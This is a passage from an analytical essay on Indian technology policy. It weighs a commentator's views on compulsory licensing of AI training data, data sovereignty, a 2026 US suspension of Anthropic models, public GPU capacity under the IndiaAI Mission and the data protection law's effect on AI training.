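Sharan called the report "deeply regressive" and thought such proposals were "almost designed to fail". He blamed a "command-and-control mindset" and argued that market-based mechanisms evolve faster than government mandates. The committee's paper gives him some support, since it says that setting rates for Indian broadcasters under an older licence "takes years". It says the process for AI will be quicker, but the right to challenge rates in court could slow that down too.

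Sharan did not answer the committee's main argument, that licensing training data would require too much bargaining. The committee estimated that the material on the internet may belong to a billion copyright owners, and no start-up can negotiate with more than a tiny fraction of them. It argued that some owners would hold out for high prices and others would refuse altogether, leaving gaps in the data that could make models less accurate or more biased. Established companies would gain an advantage because they have already collected their data.

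Markets have solved part of this problem. The paper lists deals between AI companies and large copyright owners such as the Associated Press, Condé Nast and Shutterstock. These deals show that voluntary licensing works when both sides can afford lawyers, but they offer little to individual writers, such as a Tamil poet with a blog. Collective licensing might help such writers without the government setting rates. An organisation would negotiate for a class of creators, and in some versions the law would extend its licence to non-members unless they opted out. The US Copyright Office prefers this approach to compulsory licences because government rates are difficult to undo once set. The Indian committee feared that the organisations would demand too much. Sharan doesn't discuss this option, although it would suit his preference for markets.

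### The earlier argument about music

Sharan made his fullest case against compulsory licences in a November 2019 column for The Pioneer, written with the economist Megha Patnaik. Section 31D of the Copyright Act already let radio and television stations use music without the owner's consent, at a rate set by a public body. The government was considering extending this system, called statutory licensing, to internet streaming.

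Patnaik and Sharan argued that section 31D had served its purpose, which was to get music to listeners when broadcasting was new. By 2017, All India Radio reached more than 99% of the population. They said listeners now needed more variety, which streaming could provide by connecting small regional labels with scattered audiences willing to pay. A statutory licence would stop those labels from offering a service exclusive rights, their best bargaining tool. They warned that global streaming companies would get Indian music libraries "for a pittance".

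Both columns oppose official prices. The earlier one also defended Indian rights holders against large foreign platforms, which shows that Sharan's position isn't simply that of the technology companies. The same concern applies to AI, since a blanket licence would let the richest foreign developers train on Indian films and songs whether or not their owners agreed.

But the 2019 argument applies to only some training data. A streaming service knows which songs it wants and who owns most of them, while a developer building a general model wants almost everything and may get very little value from any single work. Patnaik and Sharan's reasoning still holds for music catalogues and newspaper archives, where the committee's worry about a billion owners doesn't apply, but the committee has the better argument for the rest of the web. It could have proposed a compulsory licence only where owners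 are too numerous or too hard to find, and left the large catalogues to negotiation.

### Opposition from both sides

Neither creators nor developers got what they asked for. Every content industry group that the committee consulted wanted voluntary licensing, with the right to refuse. Most technology companies wanted an exception for text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of large amounts of material) that would have let them train without paying. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's main association and a committee member, dissented. It supported an exception that owners could opt out of, using a machine-readable notice for freely available pages and contract terms for other content.

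The committee replied that an opt-out mainly protects large companies. Small creators may not know that it exists and can't easily check whether developers respect it. MeitY supported the compulsory licence, so Sharan was opposing the ministry that leads on AI as well as the department that published the report.

"Market-based mechanisms" could describe either side's preference. Sharan seems closer to the creators, because he defends voluntary licences at market prices in his column with Patnaik, but he does not say in either column whether AI developers should need permission to train.

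Lawyers have raised other objections. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper*, argues that the committee designed a remedy without showing that training breaks existing copyright law. If it doesn't, developers would be paying for something they may already do for free. *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments* points to a conflict with open licences such as Creative Commons, under which authors let others use their work without charge. The committee could fix that fairly easily by letting authors waive their royalties.

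The courts have begun to consider the question Agrawal raises. In a case brought by the news agency ANI against OpenAI, Justice Amit Bansal of the Delhi High Court gave the first Indian decision on whether AI training infringes copyright. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) called it a "narrow escape" for OpenAI. But the order was only interim, and the Hindustan Times opinion piece *No news content for AI-training without licences* (2026) warned developers not to misread it as permission to use news without a licence.

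DPIIT extended its consultation to 6 February 2026, according to Storyboard18's *DPIIT extends consultation on generative AI–copyright framework till February 6* (2026), and the licence remains a proposal. The committee had promised a second paper by February on who owns AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe copyright. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that by early October the committee had not prepared that paper and had fallen silent.

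## National control of data and computing, and India's position abroad

Sharan began his review of 2025 for ThePrint with technology sovereignty, a country's control over the data, computing infrastructure and other technology it depends on. He wrote that the war in Ukraine, trade disputes and new export controls had revived the idea, which many once considered bad for technology, much as they considered tariffs bad for trade.

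Sharan said India returns to the idea of national control in waves. In the last one, the government wanted data generated in India to stay there. He expected the next to be about the cloud, meaning the data centres and servers that hold the data. But India also wants to process data for the rest of the world, and he asked whether it could do this while "seeking ever tighter control over data and infrastructure". He cited Europe as a warning that sovereignty "pursued without regard to market realities" often has economic costs and causes friction with other governments.

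Sharan doesn't explain why the two aims conflict, but the likely reason is that foreign companies wouldn't trust India with their data. A foreign insurer won't send its records to a data centre in Mumbai if Indian rules might stop it from moving them out again. Other governments could also copy India's restrictions, which would hurt Indian companies that handle foreign customers' data. India could avoid the first problem by restricting only data about its own residents, so the aims conflict less than he suggests.

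Sharan is right that the push for national control has come in waves. In 2018 the Reserve Bank ordered payment companies to store Indian payment data only in India. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act) was looser, allowing companies to send personal data abroad except to countries the government restricts. The Act's rules of November 2025 tightened this again by letting the government require certain large companies to keep specified data in India. Sharan gave no example of an Indian measure on cloud computing.

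### The European evidence

Sharan cited two events involving Europe. One was the US State Department's decision in December 2025 to impose visa bans on five Europeans involved in efforts to regulate American technology companies. They were Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the bloc's law on online platforms, and four leaders of groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. The department accused them of pressing American platforms to censor speech.

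The bans show that Washington will retaliate over technology rules, but the rules that prompted them covered content, not where Europe keeps its data or who owns its data centres. The closest Indian parallel is the three-hour takedown deadline.

His other example, the growing pressure in Europe to loosen data restrictions for the sake of its AI industry, was also accurate. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting developers train AI on personal data without consent in more cases. However, the proposal changes privacy law, and a country can relax its privacy rules while insisting on local data centres. Sharan's column mentions only the loosening, but Europe was also seeking more control over its technology. France and Germany held a summit in Berlin that same month on reducing Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

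### The 2019 case for staying in the talks

Sharan had made a related argument in his November 2019 Mint column about India's exit from the Asian trade pact, where he complained that India was also missing from talks on e-commerce. At the World Trade Organization, 76 countries were discussing common rules without it. India had also stayed out of the "Osaka Track", a commitment on e-commerce that 24 parties signed at a G20 summit.

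He thought India should learn from China, which was taking part in both sets of talks with the United States during a trade war. China blocked Google and Facebook and required companies to store data locally, which Sharan called "antithetical to the logic of seamless cross-border e-commerce". But he argued that staying in the talks gave China a say and encouraged reform at home, such as its recent changes to intellectual property rules. India had missed the early stages of the WTO's intellectual property negotiations in the 1980s, and by the time it joined, others had settled the main terms.

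This supports engagement better than it supports the 2025 column. China became a major digital power while keeping its firewall and data rules, so tight control and digital strength can go together, at least in a very large market. China is a less obvious model for a country that wants to process other people's data.

The WTO talks also turned out differently than he feared. The United States withdrew its demand for rules against data localisation in 2023, and the text that most participants accepted in 2024 has no such rule. India therefore lost little on this point by staying out of the talks, although it had no influence over the rest of the text.

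### The American cutoff of June 2026

The main argument against Sharan is that dependence also has drawbacks, because a country that rents its AI models and computing from abroad can lose them through a decision it has no part in. Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam AI, an Indian company that builds its own models, had warned of "technological colonisation", and Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) judged that events in June had strengthened his case. Raghavan has an interest here, since Sarvam receives support from the IndiaAI Mission.

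On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order also applied inside the United States, so it covered Indian engineers working there. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter containing the order arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the US Commerce Department later lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July.

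Indian users therefore lost two models for less than three weeks and kept all of Anthropic's others. A company that had built a product on Fable 5 had to switch without notice to a weaker model or a competitor's. The larger worry was that a longer or wider order in the future would affect businesses like Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, much more. Anthropic has announced that the company will provide Claude models to 50,000 employees.

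Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview, an earlier model with strong hacking abilities, to only a small group of American companies, and India was still seeking access in May, according to TechRepublic's *India’s Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*. By July, MeitY was building its own capacity to test critical software for weaknesses instead of waiting for Anthropic's most advanced model, Gupta (2026) reported in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*.

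S. Krishnan of MeitY raised the cutoff in Washington in late June, at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group that is building AI supply chains without China. He told Seth that US officials had said access would not be cut off "once it is provided", and added, "I think that was an assurance" (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). A spoken promise is hard to enforce, and this one doesn't cover models that India never receives, such as Mythos Preview. But India could raise the issue because it was at the summit, the kind of participation Sharan had recommended in 2019.

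### How far the cutoff weakens Sharan's argument

Sharan's review names export controls as a reason for the return of sovereignty, but it considers only the drawbacks of seeking control. That has been a serious omission since June 2026. A government that ignores the risk of a cutoff also disregards market realities, because a supplier whose service can stop overnight is worth less to its customers.

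However, the controls he criticised would not have helped. If Anthropic had run Fable 5 on servers in Mumbai and stored every Indian user's data there, the American order would still have applied, because it restricted who could use the model. India would have needed an alternative it could run itself, either an Indian model or a foreign one whose files it had already downloaded.

Indians disagree about how much to spend on such alternatives. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* describes proposals for a fund of Rs 500 billion (about $5 billion) a year, almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire budget. It also describes calls to use open-source and Chinese models. According to Outlook Business, Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the IT company Infosys, and N. Chandrasekaran, the chairman of the Tata Group, think India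 should concentrate on applications. That would also suit their companies, which build software for clients.

Open models are the cheaper protection, because no government can recall a file that is already on an Indian server. India would still depend on foreigners for the next version. The columnist Rajeev Srinivasan has a similar aim. *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty* (Srinivasan, 2026) argues that India doesn't need to win the race to build models, but should be a country that "cannot be switched off".

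The American government made an argument close to Sharan's. Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs, warned that politicians could use the idea of sovereignty to push countries into paying for copies of existing technology, according to ANI's *US Warns on AI Sovereignty Costs, Hails India as Key Tech Ally* (2026). The warning about waste is reasonable, but Helberg was advising countries to rely on suppliers that his government had just shown it could shut off. The report appeared on 30 June, the day before Anthropic's models began to return.

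The cutoff therefore greatly weakens any general claim that the drawbacks of sovereignty outweigh its benefits, but it hardly affects Sharan's narrower objection to keeping data and servers in India. He never said how much dependence he would accept. His forecast of a wave of interest in infrastructure has come true. Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government was working on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure to limit the effect of future restrictions.

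### Public computing power

India's main attempt to reduce its dependence is the IndiaAI Mission. Private companies buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models, and the government subsidises their use by start-ups and researchers. According to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved*, a minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the mission had 38,231 GPUs, available at about Rs 65 (less than one US dollar) an hour. In November the government's Digital India site still gave the total as "more than 38 thousand".

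By August the government had approved 237 projects for a combined 9.3 million GPU hours and chosen to support 20 proposals for Indian AI models, according to ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The finished models include two from Sarvam. If all 38,231 GPUs ran day and night, they would provide 9.3 million hours in about ten days. This suggests that much of the pool is idle, though it is unclear whether the figure includes the companies training the 20 models, which probably need the most computing power.

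A senior official confirmed in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reported that the government would respond by encouraging the companies to sell spare capacity worldwide at commercial rates. It would also add 10,000 GPUs, commit to buying five years of computing time on them, and pass that time on to approved users. At the average price in earlier bids, about Rs 115 an hour, using them continuously for five years would cost around Rs 5,000 crore, or half of the mission's budget.

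Selling capacity abroad is close to the global processing hub that Sharan described, and it shows that a state programme for self-reliance can also serve foreign customers. The five-year commitment is riskier, because taxpayers would bear the loss if demand stayed weak or the chips became outdated. Later in October, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) reported that Indian AI builders were struggling to get chips, memory and power, so low demand is only part of the problem. Perhaps the builders need different chips from those in the pool, or can't wait for official approval.

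Spending has also been slow. By 9 February 2026 the government body that runs the mission had received Rs 401 crore, or 3.9% of the planned total, according to veda.ng, a personal website that cites a parliamentary answer.

The mission can't make India independent, because GPUs are, as Digital India admits, "primarily manufactured in one country". But owning imported chips is safer than renting a foreign model. An export ban would stop India from buying more chips, but those already in its data centres would keep working. That is a good argument for some public computing power, even if the government has bought more than people currently use.

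Sovereignty was also a theme of India's AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) write that the summit promoted "middle powers" as an alternative to the established order, but that critics accused it of corporate capture and of physically excluding civil society. India's official position is less ambitious than the word "sovereignty" suggests. At the Pax Silica summit four months later, Krishnan said there was broad agreement that no country could build the entire AI ecosystem alone (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026). Sharan is not known to have commented on the Delhi summit, public computing power or Indian AI models.

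### The data protection law and AI training

The DPDP Act governs what companies may do with personal data, wherever they store it. *DPDP Act will change how we interact with the internet*, an unsigned Koan article that ThePrint published soon after the government issued the Act's rules in November 2025, argues that India has no regulator able to set clear standards. The Act creates a Data Protection Board, but the board's job is to punish violations, with fines of up to Rs 250 crore. The writers expected companies facing large fines and little guidance to become too cautious, as they said had happened in Europe.

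They also doubted that consent would work well, because people would receive many notices and read few of them, and AI in cars and household appliances would make informed consent harder still. They wrote that India "may eventually need to explore alternative approaches" but didn't name any. Their complaint about the regulator is a request for more government capacity, like Garg and Sharan's call for specialists.

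Consent covers only a stated purpose, which makes it difficult for AI developers to reuse data. A bank that collected customers' messages to answer complaints, for example, would generally need to ask each customer again before training a chatbot on them. European law lets companies process some data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the effect on the person, but PSA Legal's *India's adtech reckoning* explains that companies in India can't use this justification. Customers who agree can also withdraw consent later. The bank would then have to delete their messages, though it can't easily remove what a trained model has learned from them.

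The Act doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which gives developers more freedom with public material. A developer could train on a woman's own public blog post about her illness, but the exemption wouldn't cover a friend's post about it, and software that copies billions of pages can't reliably tell the two apart.

Sharan's European evidence is more useful here than in his argument about the cloud. The European Commission wants to make it easier for developers to rely on legitimate interests, a legal ground that the Indian Act doesn't offer. Europe's rethinking of its own rules is therefore a reason for India to reconsider its dependence on consent.

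Companies have until May 2027 to comply with the Act's main provisions, and many are far from ready. PSA Legal cites a study of cookie notices on India's 50 most visited websites, which found that only three (6%) were ready for the new standard of consent.

### Sharan's 2024 forecasts

Sharan's own signed comments on the Act are brief. In *India's 2024 General Election*, Sharan (2024) predicted that the data protection rules would pass unchallenged but might come late. They came 17 months later. He also noted that technology companies might lobby against some technical requirements, such as dashboards for managing consent, but he didn't say whether he agreed with the companies.

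The election had left the ruling party dependent on allies, and Sharan expected power to be more dispersed. He wrote that this would let technology companies move between ministries with competing agendas, which was "arguably also in the public interest" because government bodies need time to develop expertise. The point about expertise fits his later support for specialists. He didn't discuss the risk that companies might escape rules the public needs by choosing the friendliest ministry.

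The government had shelved its plan for the Digital India Act until after the election, according to New America's *Predicting the Direction of Digital Sovereignty in Post-Election India*. Sharan blamed problems with the plan's design and thought that, without a strong supporter in government, it might not return for "another year or two". That forecast was, if anything, too optimistic, as the plan doesn't appear to have returned two and a half years later. He also expected the government to amend the existing IT rules in the meantime, as it did in February 2026 with the rules on AI-generated content.
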